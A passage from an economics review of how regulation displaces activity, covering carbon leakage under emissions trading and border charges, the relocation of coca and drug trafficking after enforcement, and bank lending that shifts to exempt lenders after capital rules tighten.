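Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, tested for leakage among 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which owned a covered plant. These companies already had sites in several regions, so they could move production more cheaply than most. They reported their emissions by region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects such data for investors. If covered companies had moved emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014, the European share of their emissions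 should have fallen relative to that of the uncovered companies. It did not, even in industries that the European Commission considers at risk of leakage.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues then estimated how much leakage they could have failed to detect. They took the largest fall in the European share that they could not statistically rule out, about 1.3 percentage points a year, and treated all of it as leakage. On that basis, leakage accounts for at most 14% of the covered companies' reductions in Europe.

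The study's results in tonnes are much less precise. Covered companies cut European emissions by about 0.52 million tonnes a year more than uncovered ones, while their emissions elsewhere rose by about 0.11 million tonnes more. The rise is not statistically significant, but taken literally, these estimates imply a leakage rate of 21%, with a confidence interval that extends to about 90%. The 14% limit is tighter because it comes from shares, which give every company equal weight. A few very large emitters could move a lot of carbon without much effect on the average share. The study is therefore good evidence that the typical multinational did not relocate its emissions, but weaker evidence about the total amount relocated.

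It also covers only transfers within a company. If a European steelmaker loses an order to an Indian competitor, the European company's records show a fall in Europe and no rise anywhere else.

German data show that investment can move abroad while emissions mostly stay. *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?* (Koch and Basse Mama, 2019) compares investment outside the EU by covered German multinationals with that of matched uncovered firms. The average effect was −0.2%, but the standard error was 0.16, which, if read as a proportion, allows for changes of about 30% either way. Among a small group of firms with less capital tied up in plant, investment outside the EU rose by 52% (±47 percentage points). Covered firms in general increased their number of affiliates outside the EU by 28% (±24 percentage points).

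The firms that moved investment were mostly in fairly clean industries such as mechanical engineering. According to MCC's *Little to no evidence for alleged industrial exodus due to climate policy* (2019), a press release from the institute that carried out the research, they produced only 3% of Germany's covered emissions. Leakage would have been small even if they had moved everything they owned. Koch and Basse Mama suspect that firms set up the new affiliates to prepare for possible later moves, in which case the early data would understate the eventual leakage.

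Other evidence points against large-scale relocation. A study by aus dem Moore, Großkurth and Themann (2019) found that covered manufacturers increased their fixed assets on average. However, in a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six European countries, cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, covered firms were more likely than others to say that future carbon prices might make them downsize in Europe. Firms have an interest in saying this because it strengthens the case for exemptions.

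### Larger estimates

Misch and Wingender argue that studies of carbon prices find little leakage because the prices have been low and have varied little. They instead used energy prices, which differ much more between countries, largely because of taxes. Their data cover 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. A 10% rise in energy prices lowered a sector's domestic emissions by about 5.2% and the carbon in its exports by about 3.2%, but had almost no effect on the carbon in imports.

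To turn these into a leakage rate, they divide the rise in net carbon imports by the fall in domestic emissions. The 15 countries that made up the EU before 2004 emitted 1,384 million tonnes a year in the sectors studied, exported 298 million tonnes in goods and services, and imported 790 million. A 10% rise in energy prices therefore cuts their emissions by about 72 million tonnes, cuts exported carbon by 9.6 million and raises imported carbon by 1.2 million. The leakage rate is (9.6 + 1.2)/72, or 15%.

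The average leakage rate across all countries is 25%, but this gives Luxembourg the same weight as the United States. Small economies that trade a lot have high rates (44% for Luxembourg), and large ones have low rates (14% for China and 7% for the United States). A group of countries acting together has a lower leakage rate than its members would separately, because emissions that shift between members through trade are still regulated.

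These estimates have errors in both directions. Misch and Wingender assume that foreign buyers consume as much carbon as before, so that other producers replace every tonne of lost exports. Some buyers would go without, which would lower leakage. They also leave out the effect of cheaper fuel, which would raise leakage. The estimate for exports is also imprecise, with a standard error about half its size.

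Aichele and Felbermayr estimated still higher leakage, about 40%, from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which some industrial countries agreed to limit emissions. Critics object that the commitments applied to whole countries, which makes their effects hard to separate from other economic changes at the time. The estimate of 15% for the European bloc seems a more credible starting point, and it is not far from the upper limit that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found for transfers within companies.

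### Power markets in the United States

Electricity is much easier to move. A buyer on a shared grid can switch from a covered power station to an uncovered one within minutes, and nobody has to build anything if the second station has spare capacity.

In 2009, ten north-eastern states began the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which caps emissions from power stations. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal generation fell in these states and gas generation rose in the surrounding regions. An earlier version, *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), found that coal plants in the RGGI states used 10 percentage points less of their capacity, while efficient gas plants used 12 points more in Pennsylvania and 6 points more in Ohio. Transmission from those two states also rose relative to transmission to other uncapped regions, which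 supports the idea that their gas plants were replacing the coal.

The early version put leakage at a quarter to a third of the apparent reduction. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) reports that the later results imply about 50%. Total emissions still fell because gas is cleaner than coal, so the share of emissions that moved was smaller than the share of output that moved.

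This happened while shale drilling was making gas cheap, so the policy's effect is hard to isolate. One of the studies in Chen and colleagues' review attributes more of the shift to gas prices than to RGGI. Munasib and co-authors compared the region with a weighted blend of other states and found that RGGI reduced emissions from coal but not total emissions from electricity. They also found some leakage to neighbouring states.

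Fuel markets could add to total leakage. Daubanes and colleagues modelled a leakage rate of 42% from replacing coal with gas, but noted that American coal exports and world gas production had also increased. Counting those increases could raise the estimate above 100%. A researcher who looks only at power stations in neighbouring states would miss leakage through fuel markets.

California imports about a third of its electricity. To prevent leakage, its emissions trading system has required importers to surrender permits for the emissions from that power since it became binding in 2013. In a model by Caron and colleagues, leakage was still 45%. The rule's weakness is resource shuffling. Suppose a company outside California owns a hydroelectric dam and a coal plant, and has been selling the coal power to California. It can now sell California the dam's power and send the coal power to its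 other customers. California then records a large reduction in emissions even though both plants run exactly as before.

Lo Prete and colleagues simulated leakage of 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016. They also compared western power stations with similar ones on the separate eastern and Texan grids, because any plant on the western grid might have received displaced generation. The recorded data were consistent with leakage of 41% to 218% in 2013 and 17% to 177% in 2016. These ranges include the simulated figures but are too wide to confirm them. They suggest that leakage was substantial in 2013, despite the charge on imports.

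### China's pilot schemes

China tested emissions trading in several cities and provinces before setting up a national system. The average price in the pilots was only about $5 a tonne, yet researchers found more relocation there than in Europe. Two of the studies in Chen and colleagues' review found that covered firms shifted emissions to sister companies outside the pilot areas. Others found that covered firms set up more subsidiaries in uncovered parts of China and abroad within about three years of the pilots' start.

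The boundaries of the pilots probably explain much of this. A firm that moves production from one Chinese province to another keeps the same currency, national laws and customers, and may already own a suitable plant. Chen and colleagues also suggest that energy-inefficient economies respond more strongly to a carbon price. The measured shift may be exaggerated, because comparing investment in covered and uncovered regions can count the same relocated plant twice.

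Electricity seems to have been different. State-regulated monopolies run China's transmission and distribution, so a buyer cannot simply switch to a cheaper plant across the boundary. Chen and colleagues consider leakage through power trading less likely in China than in the United States.

However, regulating a small area does not always cause leakage. Firms covered by the emissions trading systems in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also reduced emissions at sites the systems did not cover, apparently because they used the same energy-saving methods everywhere. This diffusion of benefits occurred within firms, where knowledge spreads easily.

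### Why measured leakage in Europe is low

Free permits are one possible explanation. The EU gave much of its heavy industry free permits to protect it from foreign competition. A firm with free permits still gains by cutting emissions, since it can sell the permits it doesn't need, but its total costs rise much less than if it had to buy them. If it has to keep a plant open to keep receiving permits, closing the plant also means losing a subsidy. Most of the European trade studies cover years when free permits were plentiful.

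These findings are consistent with free permits having prevented leakage, but they don't prove it. The industries with the most free permits showed no leakage, and the German firms that did move investment were outside the energy-intensive sectors the permits were meant to protect. But plants in those protected sectors are also the most expensive to move, which would produce the same pattern.

Low prices alone are a weaker explanation. Permits cost between €5 and €32 in the German study period, but prices were also low in the Chinese pilots and RGGI, and activity moved anyway. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the effect of price directly and found that when permits cost more, covered companies emitted less both in Europe and abroad. However, permits were most expensive in 2008, just before a recession that hit heavy industry worldwide, so the recession could account for part of the fall.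 European permit prices also rose far above €32 in the early 2020s, and results from the earlier years may not hold at higher prices.

Short studies could miss relocation in industries whose plants last for decades. A steel company is unlikely to abandon a working furnace, but may build the next one elsewhere. The Chinese results show that investment can respond within three years, so short study periods alone do not explain the European findings. Long plant lifetimes could still explain why heavy industry had not moved by 2014, when the longest European company study ends.

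The cost of moving explains more of the pattern across cases. Leakage was high in American electricity, where switching suppliers costs almost nothing. Investment moved between Chinese provinces, and German firms with little capital tied up in plant also moved theirs, but investment hardly moved in European heavy industry. The comparison is informal, since the cases differ in many other ways, but it suggests that forecasters should consider the cost of moving before the strictness of the rule.

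Part of the gap between forecasts and measurements comes from differences in method that are not specific to Europe. Models add up leakage across the whole economy, while a typical ex-post study measures one route. Leakage through fuel prices is especially hard to measure after the fact, because cheaper fuel reaches every country and leaves no unaffected comparison group. Many models also assume that capital cannot move between countries, which rules out investment leakage, the kind with the strongest recorded evidence. Forecasts and measurements agree best for electricity, perhaps because power from different producers is identical and the route is easy to observe.

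### Border charges

A border charge, or border carbon adjustment, makes importers pay for the emissions from producing their goods. Suppose producing a tonne of steel abroad emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, European permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the foreign producer has already paid a carbon price of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home. The importer owes 2 × (80 − 10) = €140. Added to the €20 already paid abroad, this equals the €160 that a European producer with the same emissions would pay for permits.

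The deduction gives other governments a reason to introduce their own carbon prices, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the importing country. If they do, carbon pricing covers more emissions, which reduces leakage more reliably than the charge itself.

In models, border charges reduce leakage but do not stop it. Branger and Quirion estimate that they lower the leakage rate by 6 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues' review puts the reduction at 8. Compared with average forecasts of 14% and 27% respectively, that removes roughly 30% to 45% of the leakage. A charge on imports does not address leakage that occurs because fuel gets cheaper or because domestic producers lose customers abroad, and Misch and Wingender found that lost customers abroad accounted for most of the leakage. Branger and Quirion find that charges work best when they cover all sectors and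 refund the carbon cost of exports.

Importers can also respond by shuffling. A foreign steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, as power companies did in the California example. If a charge applies to steel but not to things made of steel, manufacturers can move the next stage of production abroad and import the finished product.

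The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has been fully in force since January 2026. The EU created it to replace free permits (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). It applies to imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*). In November 2026 the European Commission set detailed rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad. The rules explicitly include Turkey's trading system (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The mechanism will extend to imports into Norway and Iceland from 1 January 2027 (Silva, 2026, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*).

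On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to close part of the gap for finished products. Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, reports that the charge would cover 417 more products from 1 January 2028, with an "emergency brake" if prices spike. Both institutions must still formally adopt the deal.

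Charges have applied for less than a year, so there is no sound ex-post estimate of how much leakage the mechanism prevents. Import data alone will not provide one, because a fall in dirty imports could mean cleaner production or only that producers are sending the dirty goods to other countries. Exports may be more informative, because European exporters will lose free permits and a charge on imports gives them no protection in foreign markets. If their sales and emissions move abroad as the permits disappear, and no other support replaces the permits, that would be the best evidence so far that free permits had been limiting leakage.

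## Relocation of illegal supply: coca eradication and drug interdiction

In the carbon cases, activity moved most where moving cost least. Moving the illegal drug trade costs very little, and many researchers expect enforcement to do almost nothing except relocate it. They call this the balloon effect, because squeezing one end of a balloon makes the other end swell. In *Balloon effects in coca crops in the Andean region (1990-2009)*, Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España quote a definition by the drug policy researcher Peter Reuter, in which a crackdown in one location moves the trade to another "with no more than temporary inconvenience to the participants", and users see little change in price or availability. This implies a displacement rate of nearly 100%.

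### Why theory predicts high displacement

The supply-and-demand formula supports this view if the forecaster uses the right demand elasticity. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) cites an estimate of about −0.5 for cocaine. If uncovered growers produce 60% of the coca and have a supply elasticity of 1, the displacement rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

But destroying coca raises the price of coca leaf, which is a tiny part of what a user pays. Most of cocaine's value comes from getting it to the user (Friesendorf, 2005, *Squeezing the balloon?*). Traffickers can therefore pay farmers more to replace the missing coca without raising the retail price much. Suppose leaf accounts for 1% of the retail price and all other costs stay the same. Doubling the price of leaf then raises the retail price by 1%, and users buy 0.5% less. The elasticity of demand for leaf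 is therefore about −0.005, which raises the forecast displacement rate to 99%.

Enforcement closer to the user acts on a larger part of the price, but it has not achieved much either. Kuziemko and Levitt, cited by Dell, found that a 15-fold increase in American imprisonment for drug offences between 1980 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by only 5% to 15%. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, that would have cut consumption by 2.5% to 7.5%.

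Supply is also easy to move. Friesendorf notes that many countries have suitable growing conditions, that poor farmers have few crops that pay as well, and that governments often don't control the remote areas where coca grows. Traffickers work in many small groups, so when police break up one group, others can replace it. Moving exposes traffickers to no new kind of risk because they already hide their work and bribe officials, whereas a legal company that wants to escape a rule has to find somewhere its business is lawful or start breaking the law.

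### The air bridge between Peru and Colombia

In the 1980s most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia. Colombian traffickers bought it there as coca paste, a crude extract, then flew it to Colombia in small aircraft and refined it into cocaine. From the late 1980s the United States used the Air Bridge Denial Program to try to cut this route. American radar stations and surveillance planes tracked suspicious flights and passed the information to local air forces, mainly Peru's, which forced the planes to land or shot them down. Planners expected that coca prices would collapse once farmers lost their buyers, that farmers would then give up the crop, and that less cocaine would reach the United States.

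The first steps went roughly as planned. Friesendorf reports that when the programme intensified in 1995, the price of coca leaf in Peru's main growing valley fell from $3 to $0.40 a kilogram within nine months. Pilots who had charged about $30,000 a flight in 1994 were asking $180,000 by 1997. US State Department estimates show Peru's coca area shrinking from 115,300 hectares in 1995 to 34,100 in 2000. Over the same five years, however, Colombia's grew from 50,900 hectares to 136,200, even though Colombian police were spraying more coca than ever.

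The trade also changed in ways that hectare counts don't show. Peruvians and Bolivians began making more cocaine themselves instead of selling paste to Colombians. In Bolivia, cocaine's share of seized coca products rose from 9% in 1994 to 61% in 1995. Some traffickers switched to rivers and roads, and others flew around the radar through Brazil. The United States suspended the programme in April 2001, after Peru's air force shot down a plane carrying an American missionary family, killing a woman and her baby.

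Colombia's gain of 85,300 hectares is close to Peru's loss of 81,200, but interdiction was one of several possible causes. Colombia's coca area had been growing since at least 1992, before the programme's main phase. A fungus that appeared in Peru in 1991 destroyed an estimated 30% of the coca in the main valley. In Colombia, security forces killed or arrested the leaders of the Medellín and Cali trafficking organisations. The smaller groups that took over often could not fly to Peru, so they needed coca grown closer to home. Meanwhile, guerrillas and paramilitaries were gaining control of land where farmers could plant it. Raffo López and colleagues add that Colombian coffee growers were in crisis and saw coca as an alternative.

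Prices help to separate these explanations. A fungus that reduced supply should have raised the price of Peruvian leaf. The price fell instead, so demand probably fell more than supply did. Interdiction would have reduced demand, but so would the arrest of the Cali leaders, which also happened in 1995. Better evidence of interdiction's effect is that smuggling flights reportedly rose sharply when the shoot-downs stopped for more than a month in late 1995.

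Friesendorf concludes that the programme was one of several causes, and that the shift would have been slower and smaller without it. That seems right, but nobody knows how much smaller, so the ratio of Colombia's gain to Peru's loss is not a displacement rate.

### Comparisons between countries

A longer period gives a less tidy picture. The table uses United Nations estimates reported by Raffo López and colleagues, in hectares of coca.

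| Year | Colombia | Peru and Bolivia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 40,100 | 171,600 | 211,700 |
| 2000 | 163,300 | 58,000 | 221,300 |
| 2010 | 62,000 | 92,100 | 154,100 |

Coca cultivation appears to have been fully displaced in the 1990s, when Peru and Bolivia lost 113,600 hectares and Colombia gained 123,200. In the 2000s it shifted the other way, as Colombia stepped up spraying under Plan Colombia, a security programme heavily funded by the United States. But Peru and Bolivia gained only 34,100 hectares while Colombia lost 101,300, and the total across the three countries fell by about 30%. The estimates are rough, and the UN figure for Colombia in 2000 is 20% higher than the American one. Even so, full displacement is hard to reconcile with the changes in the 2000s.

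Schlenker (2026) writes in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, that spraying in the 2000s temporarily reduced the area planted with coca in Colombia, while cocaine production, by some measures, increased. Farmers can get around a programme that targets hectares by growing more coca on each one. Colombia has received nearly $15 billion in American aid since 2000 and still produces over two thirds of the world's cocaine.

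Several researchers have tested for a balloon effect with regressions. Rouse and Arce (2006), in *The Drug‐Laden Balloon*, studied the effect of American military aid on coca in the three countries from 1980 to 2001. They found that coca decreased in Bolivia and Peru and increased in Colombia, while the total did not change. Arce and Reales (2006), in *Violencia política, asistencia militar de Estados Unidos y producción de coca*, also looked at political violence. Aid was generally associated with less coca, but not where political violence was high, which offers another reason coca ended up in Colombia. When the coca area in the other two countries was 1% smaller, a country's own area was about 1.05% larger the next year.

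For 1990 to 2009, Raffo López and colleagues found similar elasticities of −1.06 for Colombia, −0.84 for Bolivia and −1.33 for Peru. They conclude that the net effect of repression in any one country tends to be zero.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because 1% of a large area is more hectares than 1% of a small one. In 1990, a 1% fall in Peru and Bolivia was about 1,720 hectares and a 1.06% rise in Colombia was 425, a displacement rate of 25%. In 2000, the same elasticity implies a gain of 1,730 hectares in Colombia for a loss of 580 in Peru and Bolivia, a rate of almost 300%. An elasticity close to −1 is therefore compatible with almost any displacement rate. The paper's own figures also show the total area falling in the 2000s.

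The regressions are also weak evidence of cause and effect. They show that coca area rose in some countries as it fell in others, but that could also have happened if war in Colombia encouraged planting while Peru's economy recovered. About twenty years of observations from three countries are too little data to rule out many such explanations.

### Spraying and neighbouring municipalities

Dávalos and Morales (2022), in *Diffusion of crime control benefits: Forced eradication and coca crops in Colombia*, looked for the balloon effect on a much smaller scale, using annual satellite surveys of 1,116 Colombian municipalities from 2001 to 2015. During those years the government destroyed coca by spraying herbicide from aircraft and sending workers to uproot the plants.

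They model the yearly change in a municipality's coca area as depending on how much coca the authorities destroyed there and in bordering municipalities the year before. The model also includes the change in coca area in those neighbours, because coca area tends to rise and fall together in places that share a climate and an armed conflict, and an analyst could mistake this shared trend for a spillover. It allows for permanent differences between municipalities and removes any change common to the whole country in a given year.

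Each hectare sprayed was associated with 0.09 fewer hectares of new coca in the same municipality the next year, and 0.07 fewer in neighbouring ones. That is a displacement rate of about −78%, a diffusion of benefits similar to that found in policing. Each hectare uprooted by hand was associated with 0.06 fewer hectares locally, with no significant effect on the neighbours. Dávalos and Morales suggest that farmers who know about spraying nearby fear for their own fields. In an earlier interview study, growers said they knew spraying was under way because they could see the aircraft at the airport.

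Indigenous reserves were an exception. After the government began allowing spraying inside them in 2007, coca increased in the municipalities with reserves and even more in neighbouring ones. Dávalos and Morales think growers may have moved their crops across municipal boundaries.

The main result warrants some caution because the authorities sprayed where there was already a lot of coca. If coca cultivation tends to fall after a peak, spraying will look effective, both in the sprayed areas and in neighboring ones, even if it does nothing.

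A study with a stronger design found a smaller local effect. In 2006 Colombia promised not to spray within 10 kilometres of its border with Ecuador. *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, 2017) compares land on either side of the 10-kilometre line and estimates that spraying one more hectare reduced coca by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares. Dávalos and Morales report that only about 9% of sprayed coca survived, so growers apparently replaced nearly everything they lost. Even the small estimate could be too high, because any grower who moved into the unsprayed band would have made spraying look more effective.

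The municipal results are compatible with the shift from Peru to Colombia. They concern effects between neighbouring municipalities within about a year, and the likely cause is farmers' fear of losing a crop. The shift between countries took most of a decade, covered hundreds of kilometres, and began partly with interdiction, which drove away buyers instead of threatening fields.

The municipal model could not have detected that kind of displacement. Suppose spraying 100 hectares eliminates 9 hectares of coca in one municipality and 7 next door, and the shortage then leads growers across Colombia and Peru to plant 16 more. Total cultivation would not change, but the model would still show a reduction of 16 hectares, because it leaves out Peru and subtracts changes common to all of Colombia. The study's maps are consistent with such displacement. Coca was concentrated in the Amazon region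 in 2001, and by 2015 there were also clusters on the Pacific coast and in the north.

### Diverted drug routes in Mexico

Dell's study of Mexico improves on this work by using crackdowns that happened largely by chance, and by predicting where the drugs would go before checking whether they went there.

In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón, of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), began sending troops and federal police against drug traffickers. Mayors from his party were more likely to ask for that help. But municipalities that vote heavily for the PAN differ from others in many ways, so Dell compared only municipalities where the party had narrowly won or lost. The main sample contains 152 municipalities where the PAN won or lost an election in 2007 or 2008 by no more than five percentage points. The municipalities it won and those it lost had similar incomes, politics and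 earlier levels of violence.

The crackdowns made the municipalities where they took place far more violent. Municipalities with a new PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 residents each year than those with a new mayor from another party. Most of the victims were traffickers killed by other traffickers. Dell's evidence suggests that rivals were fighting for territory after the crackdowns had weakened the traffickers who controlled it.

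To find out where the drugs went, Dell built a model of the Mexican road network. In the model, every municipality that produces marijuana, heroin or methamphetamine sends its drugs to the American border or a major port by the shortest route. When a narrowly elected PAN mayor takes office, the model closes that municipality to drug traffic and recalculates the routes. A distant town may gain a route for reasons unrelated to the town itself. A second version, in which traffickers also avoid crowded border crossings, gave similar results.

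Dell then checked the predictions against drug seizures. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the chance of a seizure there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7%, and the value of seizures rose by about 18%. Seizures of cocaine, which usually enters Mexico along the Pacific coast and travels by different roads, did not change. If the increase had come from police searching harder, they should have found more cocaine too. Dell also ran the model 1,000 times with randomly chosen closures, and the real effect on the value of seizures was more than three standard deviations above the average from those runs.

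Violence also rose along the new routes. When a municipality gained a route, the monthly chance of a drug-related killing went from 4.8% to 6.2%. The total increase in violence was about 30 times as large in the municipalities with crackdowns as elsewhere, although the model probably misses some of the diverted traffic.

Dell found no significant change in seizures or violence in municipalities bordering those where the PAN had narrowly won. Looking only at neighbors would have missed the displacement, because traffickers sought the next-shortest route to the United States, which often ran elsewhere. In a trade that runs along a network, the best place to look for displacement is the cheapest alternative route, which may be far from the crackdown.

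The 18% rise in seizures can't be converted into a displacement rate without knowing how much each road carried before the crackdowns and what share of it the police seized, and Dell knew of no data on either. The rise is also not statistically significant when the sample includes elections up to 2010. The study gives good evidence that traffic moved but cannot show how much of it stopped. Dell thinks a large, lasting fall in supply is unlikely, partly because Mexico's share of the American heroin market grew during the crackdown.

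### The Taliban's opium ban

Afghanistan produced about 80% of the world's illicit opium, the raw material for heroin, until the Taliban banned the crop in 2022 (KabulNow, 2026), so the ban tests what happens when a restriction covers most of the world's supply. *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime [UNODC], 2025) estimates that the area under opium poppy fell from 232,000 hectares in 2022 to 10,200 in 2025. Production fell from about 6,200 tonnes to 296, according to *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (Euronews, 2025).

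Some opium cultivation moved from the south of Afghanistan to the north-east, where the Taliban have met more resistance (Dawn, 2025, *Opium cultivation down 20pc in Afghanistan, UN says*). But even if every remaining hectare had moved there because of the ban, the new fields would replace less than 5% of the old ones.

Growers in other countries, including Myanmar, another major producer, have evidently not replaced all the lost Afghan opium either. Amu TV (2026), reporting on UNODC's latest World Drug Report, says that the ban is reducing heroin supplies. If Afghanistan produced 80% of the world's opium, other countries produced only about 1,500 tonnes and would have had to increase their output almost fivefold to make up the loss.

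The supply-and-demand formula would have forecast this wrongly. With an uncovered share of 0.2 and the same very low demand elasticity as for coca leaf, it predicts a displacement rate of 98%. But it assumes that other growers can expand as far as the price requires, and a fivefold expansion within three years takes a lot of land and labour in places where no government will stop the growing. The formula is more reliable for cuts that are small compared with uncovered producers' existing output.

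It is also too early to measure the full response, because traders had large stocks of Afghan opium, which UNODC estimates could last until the end of 2026 if people consume as much as they did before the ban. Selling from stock is displacement in time, and it delays both the shortage for users and the incentive for farmers abroad to plant more. The ban may not last either, since UNODC found that 85% of families in the northern provinces could not replace their income from poppy.

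The surveys measure fields and prices well, but they cannot show how much of each change the ban caused. UNODC attributes the 2025 decline to drought as well as enforcement. Drought does not explain the 95% drop in 2023 well, but it could account for much of the smaller decline in 2025. Opium prices fell by 27% in 2025, to $570 a kilogram, even though production also fell (Free Malaysia Today, 2025, *UN survey finds Afghanistan's opium farming falls 20% in 2025*). Traders may have been selling off stocks, or demand may have weakened as users and traffickers switched to synthetic drugs, but a survey of poppy fields cannot distinguish between these explanations.

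Changes in other countries are even harder to attribute. If Myanmar's poppy area grows after 2022, the Afghan ban is one possible reason, but civil war and poverty also push farmers there towards opium. The case for displacement would be stronger if buyers of Afghan opium turned to Myanmar, or if prices there rose as Afghan stocks ran out.

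## Movement to unregulated firms: bank capital rules

A borrower can avoid a lending rule without moving, because lenders covered by the rule and lenders exempt from it often compete for the same customers in the same city. Bank regulators also keep records of individual loans, so researchers can track this displacement more closely than the displacement of coca or cocaine.

### How a capital requirement works

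A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A capital requirement sets a minimum for capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. In the example below, every loan counts in full, and a regulator raises the minimum from 10% to 11%.

| | Loans | Deposits | Capital | Capital ratio |
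|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | £100 | £90 | £10 | 10% |
| Bank issues shares | £100 | £89 | £11 | 11% |
| Bank lends less | £90.90 | £80.90 | £10 | 11% |

The bank can sell £1 of new shares, or it can keep the capital it has and lend 9% less. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, give two main reasons banks often choose to lend less. Debt has tax advantages that shares lack, and investors who can't see a bank's true condition will pay only a low price for new shares. They acknowledge that some economists doubt capital is so expensive.

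If capital does cost more, lenders with a lower requirement have an advantage. Suppose shareholders expect 10% a year and depositors accept 3%. A bank that must fund 11% of each loan with capital pays 3.77% for its money, while a competitor that needs only 8% pays 3.56%. The competitor can undercut the bank by about a fifth of a percentage point and earn the same profit.

### Foreign branches in Britain

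Aiyar and colleagues studied Britain from 1998 to 2007, when the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank. The minimums ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%. They applied to 104 banks in the sample, including subsidiaries of foreign banks, which are separate companies. The 173 foreign branches, which are legally part of a parent bank abroad, were exempt and answered to the parent's home regulator, which typically required 8%.

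When the FSA raised a bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, growth in the bank's lending to non-financial businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over that quarter and the next three. The amount of capital the banks held did not change significantly, so they seem to have met the new minimum by shrinking their assets.

Aiyar and colleagues tested whether branches filled the gap by comparing each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. A slump in an industry would reduce lending by both groups, so they used only the changes in regulated lending that the FSA's decisions could explain. For each percentage point by which those decisions reduced the growth of regulated lending, the growth of branch lending rose by about 3 points.

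Branches were much smaller than regulated banks, with average lending of £0.63 billion against £9.5 billion, but there were more of them. The displacement rate is therefore

3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) = 0.33

Branches replaced about a third of the lending that regulated banks cut, although on these averages they did only about 10% of all lending. With a third of the cut replaced and 90% of lending covered by the rules, the supply-and-demand formula from the first section implies that uncovered lenders respond to price about five times as strongly as borrowers do. That is plausible for a branch, which can draw on its parent's money and already has staff and customers in London.

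The one-third figure is rough because it multiplies an average response by an average size, and the regression gives a tiny branch as much weight as a large one. If small branches responded most strongly, the true rate is lower. But the figure could also be too low, because it leaves out loans made directly from abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds or shares. A companion paper, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues, 2014), found no evidence of leakage through bonds and shares.

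### Why the British changes resemble an experiment

Aiyar and colleagues argue that the FSA did not raise capital requirements in response to banks' loans going bad. Banks with bad loans would probably have lent less even without higher requirements. The FSA's reviews concentrated on how banks were organised and reported their affairs, and supervisors did not have to analyse lending growth. Loan losses explained only about 1% of the variation in requirements, and neither past nor future losses predicted when a requirement would change.

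This makes the changes close to random across banks, but their timing was less random. The average requirement tended to be higher when the economy was growing faster, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.64. A strong economy could also have brought branches more business, which would make leakage look larger than it was. But the estimated branch response stayed between 2.7 and 3.3 points when the researchers controlled for economic growth, inflation and employment in each industry.

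Uluc and Wieladek (2015), in *Capital requirements, risk shifting and the mortgage market*, used records of every British mortgage issued between spring 2005 and spring 2007. A one-percentage-point rise in a bank's capital requirement reduced the size of its loans by 5.4%, while loans from competing banks grew by roughly the same amount. The published version, *Capital requirements, monetary policy and risk shifting in the mortgage market* (2018), puts the reduction at 4%.

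If the rise and the fall refer to comparable amounts of lending, displacement was close to 100%. Most of the displaced lending must have gone to other regulated banks, since 15 banks made over 99% of loans to households. Such displacement is to be expected when a regulator tightens the rule for one bank at a time, because customers can get much the same mortgage from another bank. The result is only weak evidence of what would happen if the rule were tightened for every bank at once.

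The mortgage data also show displacement inside the regulated bank. Borrowers with a poor credit history got loans as large as before, and Uluc and Wieladek conclude in *Unintended consequences of higher capital requirements* that the stricter requirement pushed banks into riskier mortgages, a change that a count of loans would not show. Riskier loans pay more interest, and a bank short of capital can rebuild it from profits.

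Some borrowers cannot replace bank credit when capital requirements rise. *The Real Effects of Capital Requirements and Monetary Policy* reports that a 1% increase in requirements cut the asset growth of small and medium-sized British firms by 6.9% in the first year of a new banking relationship. Firms with other sources of finance showed no effect, so displacement protected only the firms that could raise money elsewhere.

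### Lending across borders and reciprocity

Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2016), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Action*, found a pattern similar to that of the British branches in lending by foreign banks in 38 countries from 2005 to 2013. After a country tightened its capital rules, foreign banks' lending to its households and businesses grew 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points faster per quarter. They found no significant increase after a country tightened lending standards, for example by limiting the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house.

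They attribute the difference to what each rule regulates. A capital requirement applies to the lender, so a foreign bank may be exempt. Anyone who sells a mortgage in the country must follow a limit on mortgage size, because that rule applies to the product.

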